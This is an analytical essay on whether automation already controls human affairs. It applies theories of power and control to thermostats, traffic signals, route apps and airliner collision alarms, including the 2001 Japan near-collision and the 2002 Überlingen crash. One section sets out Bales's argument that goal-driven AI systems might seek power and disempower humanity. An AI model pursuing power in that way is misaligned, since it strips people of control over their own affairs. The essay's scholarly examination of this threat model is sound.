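# Do automated systems already control human affairs, and what would that mean for arguments about AI takeover?

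## What does it mean to say that machines already control human affairs?

An automated system is a device or program that senses something about its surroundings, selects a response and carries it out without a person deciding each case. Examples include a household thermostat and the software that picks the next video in a feed. Over the past century engineers have put such systems into transport, energy supply, finance, communication and public administration, and people routinely act on their outputs. They stop at red lights, take the turning a phone recommends and live on benefit payments calculated by a program. Some writers conclude that machines already control human affairs. Others reply that a device without a mind has no more power than the weather, or that any power belongs to the people who own and run the device. This dispute matters to the debate over whether future artificial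 intelligence (AI) might take power away from humanity, because people on both sides of that debate appeal to existing automation.

### The claim and its history

The science historian George Dyson (2019) stated this claim most clearly in *Childhood's End*. He wrote that people used to give computers instructions, but now most people, most of the time, are following instructions from computers.

In Dyson's history, programmers at first controlled the machines by writing their instructions. Then computers multiplied faster than programmers could write instructions for them, and machines began to pass instructions to other machines. A small number of people and companies grew enormously rich from this. Dyson says that in the latest stage even they have lost control, and "No one is at the controls." There is more code than ever, and it is hard to find anyone directing it.

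Dyson's reason is that some models have turned into the things they used to depict. People assume that a search company builds a model of human knowledge for the public to query, or that a mapping company builds a model of road traffic for drivers to look at. But if enough drivers follow a live traffic map, their responses produce the traffic that the map then reports. The traffic is then under control, although no central model of it exists apart from the traffic itself. Dyson says the same of the search engine, which began as a map of human meaning and came to define it, and of the social network, which became the set of relationships it was supposed to chart. He likens the resulting organisations to analog computers, which work on continuous quantities such as voltage rather than strings of bits, and whose complexity lies in how the parts connect rather than in a written program. Such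 a network could steer a great many people without anyone having written down where to steer them.

The essay is short and contains no measurements, so "most of us, most of the time" is an impression. Its claims about control are also in tension. Dyson calls it self-deception to imagine that individuals or individual algorithms are in control, but right afterwards he writes that "new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. If gatekeepers rule, then someone or something is in control, and Dyson doesn't say whether that is a company, its owners or the network itself.

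Earlier versions of the claim are also unclear about what, if anything, is in control. The English novelist Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. He wrote that machines were "gaining ground upon us", that more and more men spent their lives as slaves tending them, and that the machines lacked only a way to reproduce without human help. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. He built on the letter in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that had long ago destroyed most of its machinery. The mathematician Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He argued that thinking machines would not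 die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so at some stage people should expect them to take control in the way *Erewhon* describes. The American philosopher John Dewey had given a different explanation in 1926, writing that the instrument becomes a master "not because it has a will but because man has not". The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses the passage as an epigraph in *Automatic Authorities*.

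Turing placed machine control in the future, while Butler and Dyson thought it had already begun. Dewey, unlike the other three, did not attribute control to the machines themselves. He thought people end up serving their tools because they have failed to form purposes of their own, and that any remedy must come from the people themselves.

### Dependence, influence and control

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that people depend on machines, that machines influence people, and that machines control people. People often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

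People depend on a machine if they would suffer serious loss if it stopped. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a truck driver who neither designed nor built his truck's brakes and can only check them, use them and report faults. His life depends on the brakes, but nobody would say that they direct him. Butler's closing inference confuses this kind of dependence with control. If people cannot destroy their machines, it follows that they cannot do without them, but not that they serve them. Butler himself supplies a counterexample. He remarks that if all the animals in Great Britain except man died while foreign trade was cut off, the loss of human life would be fearful. Humans therefore depend heavily on cattle and sheep, but by his own account humans still rule them.

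Something has influence when its output changes what people do, believe or want. Clocks and advertisements both have influence in this sense. Influence can be small or large, and people may welcome it. For example, a driver who takes a faster road shown on her phone has changed her behaviour to get what she already wanted.

Control is a much stronger claim than influence. A controller gets the outcome it aims for across a range of circumstances, including when someone or something opposes it. Dyson mostly describes influence (people follow instructions), but his conclusion is about control. To support that conclusion, he would have to show that the influence is large and hard to escape, and that it does more than carry out some person's wishes. Theorists of power and, more recently, writers on AI risk have worked out what showing this requires.

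### Power to and power over

Political theorists distinguish two notions of power that ordinary speech mixes. *Power to* is the ability to bring about a range of outcomes, whether or not they affect anyone else. Lazar cites Peter Morriss for the broadest version, in which *power to* simply means ability. *Power over* is a relation between two parties. In the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 formulation, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

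Lazar illustrates how this can happen with an example. Alice wants Bob, who works for a competitor, to hand over confidential information. She might damage his prospects directly by breaking his arm. She might change his options by threatening to have it broken unless he complies, or by hacking his computer so that it uploads his emails to her server. Or she might change his beliefs and desires, for instance by giving him evidence that disclosure would benefit society. Lazar counts all of these as exercises of power, including the honest persuasion, so exercising power over someone need not wrong them.

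Both kinds of power can grow at once. A navigation app lets a driver find her way through an unfamiliar city, and it also lets whoever or whatever selects the routes affect where she goes. Automation has often made people more capable, but that doesn't refute Dyson's claim, nor does the fact that automation shapes their choices prove it. Lazar adds that the new abilities go mostly to people who were already well placed, though he allows that language models might do most for people who cannot now afford professional advice.

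Lazar measures A's power over B in three ways. *Degree* is how substantial and robust A's effects on B are. Deciding whether B lives is a greater degree of power than deciding which advertisements B sees. *Scope* is how much of B's life, and how many of B's choices, A can affect. *Concentration* is the number of people over whom A holds such power. Power can be high on one measure and low on another. Lazar gives a general example, to which we can add figures. Suppose ten million voters are evenly divided between two candidates, and a system makes each voter half a percentage point more likely to choose the first. No individual voter would notice, but the first candidate could expect to win by 100,000 votes. Whoever steers the system would have decided a national election while having almost no power over any one voter.

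It remains to say who holds the power when a machine stands between the person who set it up and the person it affects. Lazar's test runs, in outline, as follows. A very likely has power over B if

- what A does can make a substantial difference to B,
- A could act differently, and
- no other agent effectively controls A.

The last condition separates a power-holder from a tool. A system that merely applies rules written in advance may be only an instrument, in which case people are really subject to those who installed it. If the system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and if it works at a speed and scale beyond the effective control of its designers and operators, then "perhaps", Lazar writes, the system itself exercises power. He attaches "roughly speaking" and "very likely" to the test, and he says that meeting it implies nothing about whether the system is conscious or a moral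 agent. (Whether holding power requires a mind is a dispute in its own right.)

The condition about doing otherwise is the least clear of the three when A is a machine. A weak reading requires only that the output would differ if the input did, and nearly every automated system meets that requirement, including a light switch with a motion sensor. A stronger reading requires that the system choose among several responses open to it in the same situation. Lazar does not specify in his outline which reading he means.

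His own application of the test is also open to challenge. He calls conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. Yet in the same chapter he describes how these systems refuse certain requests under the companies' terms of service, and he says the companies thereby use the model to govern users. On that description, the refusals are an exercise of the company's power through the chatbot. Perhaps the chatbot exercises power itself in other parts of its behaviour. A company may decide in advance which topics are off limits but have no idea what the system will tell a particular user about her marriage. If so, the test should be applied separately to each kind of effect rather than to the chatbot as a whole.

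Some theorists hold that people can be subject to the power of social structures, meaning networks of roles, incentives and norms that shape what happens to people although no one decided that it should. Lazar does not claim to refute them, but reserves the word "power" for relations between agents, because other concepts can describe what structures do to people's prospects, whereas no other concept describes what one agent does to another. By that usage, if Dyson is right that no one controls the traffic map, then the map's effect on drivers is structural, and it counts as power only if the network itself is an agent. The claim that no one is in control therefore tends to count against the claim that machines control us.

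### Control as setting and reaching goals

Dahl's definition is about what A can make B do. Chin and colleagues, who work on AI governance and the social role of mathematics, instead propose defining control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. The group observed that writers who warn of humanity "losing control" to AI seldom say what control is.

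Each qualification rules out a case. Faster-than-light travel is not attainable, so failing to achieve it is not a loss of control. Nobody can *reliably* win a fair lottery, so a winner did not control the outcome. And although the sun rises every morning, as people want, humanity does not control the sunrise, because it would happen whatever people did.

The definition separates the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* that the entity uses to reach it. A person who wants a warm office is an entity, and the heating equipment is her system. The two can overlap. In the Apollo programme, the United States set the goal of landing a man on the moon, and the system that reached it included much of the American government and, at its height, up to 400,000 workers. Chin and colleagues count companies, research communities and whole nations as entities. They also count an AI if its behaviour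 is sufficiently goal-directed, and they don't require anyone to establish that it is conscious.

An entity is in control, on this account, when it meets four requirements.

**Goal-setting.** The entity must be able to set goals and keep revising them. For example, a job-seeker whose applications fail must be able to try other employers, or drop the plan and retire early. An entity that can only pursue a fixed goal lacks part of what control involves.

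**A working loop.** Its system must sense the relevant parts of the environment, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense again to find out what the intervention changed. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback in machines and organisms, which Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. To decide well, the system also needs a reasonable model of the environment, because without one it cannot anticipate what its actions will do.

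**The system must have enough capacity** to counter disturbances from its environment. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. The system needs both strength and speed. A heater must cope with a blizzard as well as a mild evening, and a sensor that took one reading a year would be useless however strong the heater was. Only the capacity that the system will actually use counts, so a powerful boiler configured never to run at full output has less effective variety than its specification suggests.

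**Aligned sub-goals.** If parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must serve the system's larger goal where they affect it. A delivery company needs its drivers to want the parcels to arrive on time, but they can also have unrelated goals, such as learning the guitar.

The last two requirements are in tension. The more latitude a company gives its drivers, the better they can deal with a closed road, but the more easily they can pursue goals other than the company's. The same holds for automated systems. Strict rules keep a program close to its designer's purpose but leave it unable to handle situations the designer did not foresee. A system flexible enough to handle those situations is harder to keep to that purpose.

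Chin and colleagues also write the definition as a function. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system that might achieve it:

f(g, s) ∈ {yes, no}

An entity is in control of a goal if the goal is plausible and the entity has at least one system available that can reliably achieve it, even if the system occasionally fails. An entity can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. This means there is no single answer to whether a person is in control, let alone humanity, and any claim about control has to specify who is in control of which goal.

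This greatly weakens Dyson's opening observation. A commuter who wants to reach the office by nine may follow her phone turn by turn and be unable to say which streets she drove along. She has little control over the route, but if the app gets her there on time more reliably than her own sense of direction did, she has more control over her arrival than before. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who calls the general pattern the control paradox. People often have to give up control at a lower level to secure a higher-level goal, as when a shepherd moves the flock by letting the dog deal with individual sheep. Following a computer's instructions is therefore compatible with being in control, and is sometimes a way to stay in control.

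The observation still matters where machines affect which goals people set. Dyson makes a claim of this kind when he says that the search engine, which once mapped human meaning, now defines it. A commuter who uses an app to get to the office has delegated only a sub-goal. But if someone opens a feed with nothing particular in mind and comes away wanting a holiday or a change of government, the feed has influenced which goals they set. The definition distinguishes these cases because the ability to set goals is half of it.

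Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, would reject the whole approach. They hold that societies and political systems reproduce themselves by their own internal logic, that outsiders can only disturb them, and that control over them is a collapsing fantasy. They recommend instead observing how a system works and shaping the conditions under which it operates. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they themselves mean by control. The reply seems right as far as it goes. A government that lowers smoking by raising the tax on cigarettes achieves its aim without ordering anyone to quit.

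### Four questions for any automated system

Lazar's account and that of Chin and colleagues complement each other fairly well. Lazar asks about a relation between two parties and says little about where goals come from. Chin and colleagues focus on goals and deliberately avoid describing control as something that one party has *over* another. The following list, which appears in neither work, combines the two accounts into a test for a particular device.

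1. **How large is its effect?** This is Lazar's first condition, with degree, scope and concentration as the measures.
2. **Does it select among options?** This joins Lazar's "ability to do otherwise" to the deciding step of the control loop. It is a matter of more or less, from a device that maps one reading to one action up to a program that compares many courses of action by their expected results.
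3. **Is there a usable override?** Lazar's last condition is that no other agent has effective control of the system. In practice that turns on whether people can stop or reverse it in the time available and at a cost that they would accept. The capacity requirement applies to the people here: a switch that takes ten seconds to reach is no override for a process that finishes in one.
4. **Who sets its goal?** This is the goal-setting requirement. The alignment requirement comes in with it, since the goal that a designer intended and the goal that a system in fact pursues may differ.

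The answers do not add up to a single score. A nuclear power station's emergency shutdown system, for example, can have an enormous effect without setting its own goal. An owner may also be able to stop a system that its users cannot, so a "no" on the override question does not settle who has the power.

A household thermostat is a good first example, partly because Chin and colleagues use one throughout and partly because it is as clear a case as any. The occupant sets the dial to 20°C. The device measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns the boiler on or off.

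The thermostat has a real but narrow effect: it changes the temperature of some rooms for the few people who live there. The household may still depend on it heavily, especially in January with an infant, which again shows that people can depend on a system that doesn't control them. Selection is minimal. The thermostat has two possible outputs, and the reading and the setting determine which one occurs, so it could do otherwise only in the weak sense that a colder room would have produced a different result. Overriding it is about as easy as it can be, since the occupant can turn the dial, switch off the boiler or open a window, and has hours to do so. The goal is the occupant's, and Chin and colleagues say outright that a thermostat does not "set and get" goals of its own. A thermostat can have a working feedback loop and plenty of capacity without controlling anything, because those features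 only describe how a system reaches a goal that someone has already set. The person who turned the dial controls the temperature by means of the thermostat.

Small changes to the example alter the answers one at a time. Suppose a landlord fixes the setting at 16°C and locks the cover. The device works as before, but the tenants can no longer override it or choose its goal, so they are subject to the landlord's power. Or suppose an energy company's program adjusts the settings of a million homes by half a degree to smooth out demand. Each household barely feels it, but the combined effect is large and concentrated in one place, as with the ten million voters. If the program also learned from experience which adjustments people tolerate, and made thousands of them an hour, no employee could say why a given house is at 18.5°C tonight. That begins to resemble the case in which Lazar thinks the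 system itself might exercise power, though the company still chose what the program should optimise and can presumably switch it off. Finally, if the boiler is too weak for a hard frost, the occupants lose control of the temperature and nothing else gains it. People tend to overlook this possibility when they talk of machines "taking" control.

The same thermostat can serve the occupant, the landlord or the energy company. Who has power over whom depends largely on who sets the target temperature and who can override it, and neither is visible on the device.

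### The takeover argument and two uses of the present

The same distinctions matter for the argument that AI might one day seize power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines AI takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He sets out the argument for it before raising doubts. Progress in AI has been fast, and it may reinforce itself as AI tools help to build better AI and profits pay for more research. AI systems already drive cars, trade stocks and operate military drones, and they are likely to become more capable than people in many fields, more numerous than people, and embedded in armies and economies. Some will be goal-driven, meaning that they select actions because those actions promote some goal, whether by design or as a result of training. Power, in the sense common in this literature, is whatever helps a wide variety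 of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, with money as the standard example. A goal-driven system will therefore tend to find power useful whatever its goal is, and more power more useful. Given their abilities, their numbers and the positions that people will have handed to them, such systems might succeed in getting it. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system's goals include respect for human flourishing, so there is no guarantee that it would use the power well. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of these steps and partly because he expects people to act against the risk. He adds that even if AI systems gained great power, it would take further argument to show that humans had lost theirs, and he distinguishes several forms that such a loss could take.

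The argument about AI takeover concerns "power to", meaning resources and abilities that serve many ends. Existing automation mostly involves "power over", meaning influence over what people do. A traffic signal, for example, has some influence over drivers' behaviour but doesn't accumulate resources or abilities. Because of this difference, the claim that machines already run things can be used in two opposite ways.

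The claim that machines already control human affairs can be used to reassure people about AI takeover. If machines have directed much of daily life for decades and people have mostly benefited, then handing over more control need not be a catastrophe. A more radical version, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021), holds that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, which provides a reply. People have never been able to dictate the course of an economy or an epidemic, but they have often been able to push it some way towards what they wanted, and they can lose that partial control. The milder version is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on how closely the systems people are being asked to accept resemble the ones they have lived with comfortably. Long experience with thermostats, for example, is evidence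 about devices whose goals people set and whose settings they can change.

The other use of the claim is as a warning. Bales sets out the argument, which starts from present deployment, that a later, goal-driven system would not need to fight for any position in a bank, a power grid or an army that people had already handed to an automated system. The argument is weakest in the step from delegation to takeover, because people hand over tasks themselves and can usually take them back, whereas takeover requires the machine to act for ends of its own. Automated devices, however many there are, are not the beginnings of a takeover if none of them has such ends, though they may well make one easier for a system that does.

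Butler's letter makes both uses within two pages. He writes that the machines will treat us kindly, as we treat our horses and dogs, and that man will probably be better off "under the beneficent rule of the machines" than in his present wild state. About a paragraph later, he demands "war to the death" against them.

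## Do traffic signals, route maps and collision alarms command people?

Transport is a good test of George Dyson's claim that most people now follow instructions from computers. Drivers stop at red lights and turn where their phones suggest. When an airliner's collision alarm sounds "climb", the pilots must climb even if an air traffic controller has just ordered them to descend. All three systems change what people do within seconds, but people comply for different reasons, and someone chose the overall result in only some cases.

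### Traffic signals

The simplest signals run on a fixed timetable. Engineers count the traffic and draw up a plan for each part of the day, and a controller in a roadside cabinet repeats the plan whether or not any cars arrive. Vehicle-actuated signals add detectors, often wire loops under the road surface. They extend a green light while cars keep coming, up to a maximum that engineers set, and can skip a side road where nobody is waiting. Adaptive systems retime whole groups of junctions as traffic changes. Two widely used adaptive systems, SCOOT from Britain's government road laboratory and SCATS from the roads authority in Sydney, date from the 1970s.

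Adaptive systems adjust three quantities. The *cycle* is the time the lights take to run through their full sequence. The *split* is the share of the cycle each direction gets as green. The *offset* is the delay between the start of green at one junction and the start of green at the next. If two junctions are 400 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h, an offset of about 29 seconds lets a group of cars reach the second light as it turns green. SCOOT predicts queues from detectors well upstream of the stop line and shifts the timings by a few seconds where that would reduce predicted delay and stops. SCATS uses detectors at the stop line to measure how fully traffic used the previous green, and adjusts the timings accordingly.

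The calculation behind a simple signal is short enough to do by hand. In 1958 F. V. Webster, a researcher at the British laboratory, published a formula for the cycle length that roughly minimises average delay at a single fixed-time junction:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

L is the lost time, the seconds in each cycle when no traffic moves because one stream is clearing the junction and the next is starting up. Y measures how busy the junction is. For each green phase, engineers divide the number of vehicles arriving per hour by the number that could cross per hour if the light stayed green, then add up the results. Suppose 720 vehicles an hour arrive on the main road and 540 on the side road, and 1,800 an hour could cross from either road if its light stayed green. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.3, so Y is 0.7. With 10 seconds of lost time, C = 20 / 0.3, or about 67 seconds. Splitting the remaining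 57 seconds of green in proportion to the ratios gives the main road about 32 seconds and the side road about 24.

The formula balances the delays caused by short and long cycles. A cycle of 33 seconds would just handle the average flow, but cars arrive irregularly, and those left over from one cycle would add to the queue in the next. A very long cycle wastes less time on changeovers but keeps people waiting at red. As the junction gets busier, the best cycle lengthens quickly, to 100 seconds when Y is 0.8 and 200 seconds when Y is 0.9.

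Engineers chose both the goal of minimising delay and whose delay to count. Webster's formula counts vehicles, so a bus with fifty passengers counts the same as a car with one, and pedestrians are left out. A city that wanted to minimise waiting time for people, including pedestrians, could use the same equipment but would need different timings. People still make these choices in adaptive systems. Operators set the longest cycle they will accept and how much priority buses get, and the software searches for timings within those limits.

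So far, machine learning has changed how engineers find signal timings more than what the timings are meant to achieve. Google's Green Light project uses driving data from its maps to model junctions and recommend new timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. In 2023 Google reported early results from 70 junctions in 12 cities, with potential reductions at the junctions of up to 30 per cent in stops and 10 per cent in emissions. These are the company's own figures for the best cases. Researchers have also trained signal controllers by reinforcement learning, though they have done much of this work in simulators. The program tries out timings and develops its own timing rule from those that earn a higher score, but a person still decides how to score them.

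Drivers stop at red lights because the law requires it, because they may be fined if they don't, and because they know that the cross traffic has a green light. The light itself cannot hold back a car. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart remarked that an observer who saw a red light only as a sign that cars would stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, would miss that drivers treat it as a reason to stop. The law can also attach different rules to the same equipment. In most of the United States a driver may turn right on red after stopping, but in New York City she generally may not. Even so, a driver who waits at three in the morning for cross traffic that never comes is obeying a timetable that no one is supervising and that she cannot lawfully ignore, although the city that installed it can change it.

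### Live route maps

Dyson offered the live traffic map as an example of control without a controller, although no law requires anyone to follow a route map. An invented example shows how far he is right.

Suppose 1,500 drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning. Road A is wide and always takes 20 minutes. Road B is shorter but gets congested, and takes 10 + x/100 minutes with x cars on it. If 300 people use road B, the map shows 13 minutes for B and 20 for A, so more drivers choose B. They keep switching until 1,000 cars are on B and it also takes 20 minutes. Then nobody can save time by changing roads, and the times on the map stop changing.

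This is a poor result for the drivers as a group. Their total travel time, in minutes, is

T(x) = 20(1,500 − x) + x(10 + x/100) = 30,000 − 10x + x²/100

The total is lowest at x = 500, at 27,500 minutes, or about 18.3 minutes per driver. At x = 1,000 it is 30,000 minutes, the same as if road B did not exist. The 500-car split does not last if drivers choose for themselves, because road B then takes 15 minutes and everyone on road A can see that switching would save nearly five. The map does not show how much a switch delays other drivers. When 1,000 cars are on B, one more adds a hundredth of a minute to each of their journeys, or ten minutes in all.

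Each driver wanted a quick trip and the company wanted to show accurate times, but nobody aimed for everyone to take 20 minutes. If control means setting a goal and reliably reaching it, as Chin and colleagues propose, then neither the people nor the map controls the pattern in this example. Dyson is right that a stable pattern can arise without anyone directing it, but stability is weaker than control, and this kind of stability is older than computers. The economist Arthur Pigou described a similar choice between two roads in 1920, and in 1952 the transport researcher John Wardrop stated the general principle that drivers settle into a pattern where no used route is slower than any other. Drivers who learned the roads by habit could reach the same result. A live map produces it sooner and extends it to back streets that only locals used to know. The map can also send too many drivers to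 the faster road. If all 1,500 drivers saw the 13-minute figure and took road B, the trip would take 25 minutes.

A company that assigned routes, by contrast, could control the traffic if all 1,500 drivers trusted its app enough to follow it without question. It could send 500 of them down road B and reach the lowest total travel time. If only 600 drivers used the app, the company could not reach that total. Even if it sent all 600 down road A, the other 900 would choose road B, which would take them 19 minutes. The app's users would have the slower trip and good reason to stop using it. To reach the best split, the company would need at least 1,000 obedient users. Its control depends on how many drivers use the app and whether they will accept a slower route.

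Companies already make some choices of this kind. Since 2021, Google Maps in the United States has defaulted to the route with the lowest expected fuel use when arrival times are similar. Drivers can change the setting, but most people leave defaults alone, so a small decision at the company can affect many trips.

Navigation apps can also affect people who never use them. They routed so many commuters through Leonia, a New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, that in January 2018 it closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour. Later that year a judge struck down the closures because the borough had not obtained the state's approval. Since declining to use the apps did not help, the residents' only remedy was to change the legal status of the roads, and courts and state officials had the final authority over that.

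### How a collision alarm works

The collision alarm in airliners is called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a type of equipment that regulators call an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). Every second, TCAS signals the transponders around it, which are radios that reply with their aircraft's altitude. It uses the replies to work out how far away each aircraft is and how fast it is closing. The time left matters more than the distance. Two aircraft ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will meet in 40 seconds.

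The warning comes in two stages. A traffic advisory sounds "traffic, traffic" and marks the other aircraft on a display, so that the crew can look for it and prepare. If the threat persists, a resolution advisory gives the crew a manoeuvre to fly, usually a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) says resolution advisories usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages and select manoeuvres in opposite directions.

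A controller has a harder time at this range. The *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, explains that radar displays refreshed only every four to ten seconds and could lag by as much as 500 feet when an aircraft was climbing or descending abruptly. A controller also has to notice the conflict, think of a solution and say it over a busy radio channel, whereas TCAS computes its manoeuvre in under a second. But standard TCAS is not connected to the flight controls, so the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and start the manoeuvre by hand within about five seconds.

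### Japan, 2001

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying a total of 677 people nearly collided off the Japanese coast. A Boeing 747 was climbing out of Tokyo, and a DC-10 from Pusan was cruising at 37,000 feet. The report by Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission gives a second-by-second account.

A trainee was handling the sector under a supervisor, and both had forgotten about the DC-10. At 15:54:15 an alert on their radar display reminded them. Twelve seconds later the trainee began ordering the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet. According to EUROCONTROL, the order was meant for the DC-10. At 15:54:34 the DC-10's TCAS issued a "descend" advisory, and a second later the 747's issued "climb". The 747's captain was still reading back the controller's order, and the word "climb" is audible behind his reply on the recording.

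The 747's captain kept descending. He told investigators that he had already reduced power and feared a stall if he pulled up, that he could see the DC-10, and that he trusted the controller to know the whole traffic situation. The DC-10's crew followed their own advisory, so both aircraft were descending. The trainee twice told the DC-10 to turn but got no reply. The supervisor then took over and ordered flight 957, which did not exist, to descend. At 15:55:02 he told the 747 to climb, but its crew did not respond.

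The aircraft passed at 15:55:11, after each crew had seen the other aircraft and swerved. EUROCONTROL's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) puts the vertical gap at an estimated 130 feet, about twice the height of a 747. The sudden manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747 and threw a drinks cart through the cabin ceiling. If the 747's crew had obeyed the first advisory, their plane would have been at 37,800 feet at that moment, about 2,100 feet above where the aircraft passed.

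### Überlingen, 2002

Seventeen months later a similar conflict killed 71 people. Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying at the same height, on a course at right angles to it. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that he was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the equipment had put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual conflict alert and had switched off the main telephone system. The controller was also moving between two workstations to deal with a late arrival at another airport.

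The two TCAS units issued traffic advisories at 21:34:42 UTC. At 21:34:49 the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly, a minute too late to keep the required separation. At 21:34:56, as the Tupolev's pilot pushed the control column forward to descend, its TCAS issued "climb" and the Boeing's issued "descend". The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, and TCAS selects directions that keep the flight paths from crossing.

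The Boeing's crew began to descend about two seconds later. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the "climb" advisory, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back briefly, which stopped the descent from steepening. Then the controller repeated his instruction and added that there was traffic to the right, although the Boeing was on the left. The Tupolev's pilot pushed the column forward again. At 21:35:10 the Boeing's TCAS called for a steeper descent, and its crew complied. They reported their TCAS descent at 21:35:19, but another aircraft's call overlapped theirs and the controller did not hear them. At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's TCAS issued "increase climb". The aircraft collided eight seconds later at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the first resolution advisories.

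TCAS could in principle have reversed its advisories and directed the Boeing to climb, but the version on board allowed this only under strict conditions. Its designers had imposed them to stop advisories from switching back and forth. One condition was that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Because both aircraft were descending, they never met the conditions. Later versions can reverse advisories in such cases.

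The BFU also judged that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS would very probably have averted it too if both crews had followed its advisories. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed the alarm, and the international rules were unclear about which should prevail. ICAO's flight procedures said that nothing in them should stop pilots using their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid.

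Failures on the ground made the conflict possible. A review commissioned by EUROCONTROL, Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), put more weight on the maintenance work, which had deprived the controller of his usual support without adequate preparation, and added that Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near-collisions. On the day German investigators published their findings, the Swiss government apologised to Russia, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004) acknowledged that people in Switzerland had made errors. The BFU thought that the missing conflict alert would have drawn the controller's attention in time, which makes the disaster partly a case of too little automation in the control room.

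### The rule that pilots follow the alarm

The Japanese commission asked ICAO for a clearer rule on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision, and the German investigators made the same request that October. ICAO then amended its procedures. The controllers' guide *ACAS* says that pilots must respond to a resolution advisory immediately and follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets the same requirements. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the manoeuvre is over.

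The main exception is that pilots need not follow an advisory if doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. A credible risk of stalling would qualify, but a vague worry about performance would not justify going the opposite way. EUROCONTROL compared two Boeing 737s that received "climb" advisories at their maximum certified altitude. One pilot decided he could not climb and descended towards an aircraft that was following its own advisory to descend. The other managed to climb only 100 feet, and even that helped. EUROCONTROL advises pilots at least to stay level in such a case.

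The rule also leaves the controller in charge until the last moment. A traffic advisory does not authorise pilots to manoeuvre, and EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* criticises crews who ignored controllers' instructions because of one. Crews may also switch off resolution advisories in certain abnormal situations.

The rule to follow an advisory applies even when pilots can see the other aircraft, though many have thought otherwise. At the time of the Japanese near-collision, the airline's procedures ranked manoeuvres based on sight above the advisory. At high altitude a pilot can easily misjudge another aircraft's height and direction, or look at the wrong aircraft. The European aviation regulator, EASA, warned in *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013) that crews might still read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft. Crews still sometimes disobey advisories.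 Learmount, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reported a later case in which a Boeing 767 crew climbed on a controller's instruction despite a "descend" advisory, and passed an Airbus with a vertical separation of 400 feet.

The BFU thought it correct in principle for the pilot to have the final decision, but pointed out that the pilot has no better basis for deciding than TCAS provides. Regulators therefore decided in advance that pilots should normally set their own judgement aside for half a minute or so, partly because the safety of a pilot who follows a "climb" advisory depends on the other pilot descending.

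### Autopilots and optimised advisories

Most crews still fly the manoeuvre by hand, and the airline association IATA lists disengaging the autopilot as part of the standard response. On some aircraft, the autopilot can fly it instead. Airbus introduced this function on the A380 in 2009 and later offered it on other models. The pilots watch the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot if something looks wrong. With this function, the aircraft follows the advisory unless the pilots intervene, whereas previously they had to act to comply.

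The advisories themselves are changing too. Engineers wrote the TCAS logic as a large set of rules and thresholds. For its successor, ACAS X, they specify what they want to avoid and let a computer work out the rules. They describe an encounter by a few quantities, such as the difference in height, the vertical speeds and the time to closest approach. They then assign a very high cost to a near-collision, a small cost to an alert, and further costs to changes such as reversing an advisory. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the cheapest action in every situation:

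Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the present situation, a is a possible advisory (including none), c is its immediate cost, and P is the probability of each situation s′ that might follow. The sum runs over those situations, and the minimum is over the advisories available in each. The result is a very large table. In flight, the system estimates which situations it might be in and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

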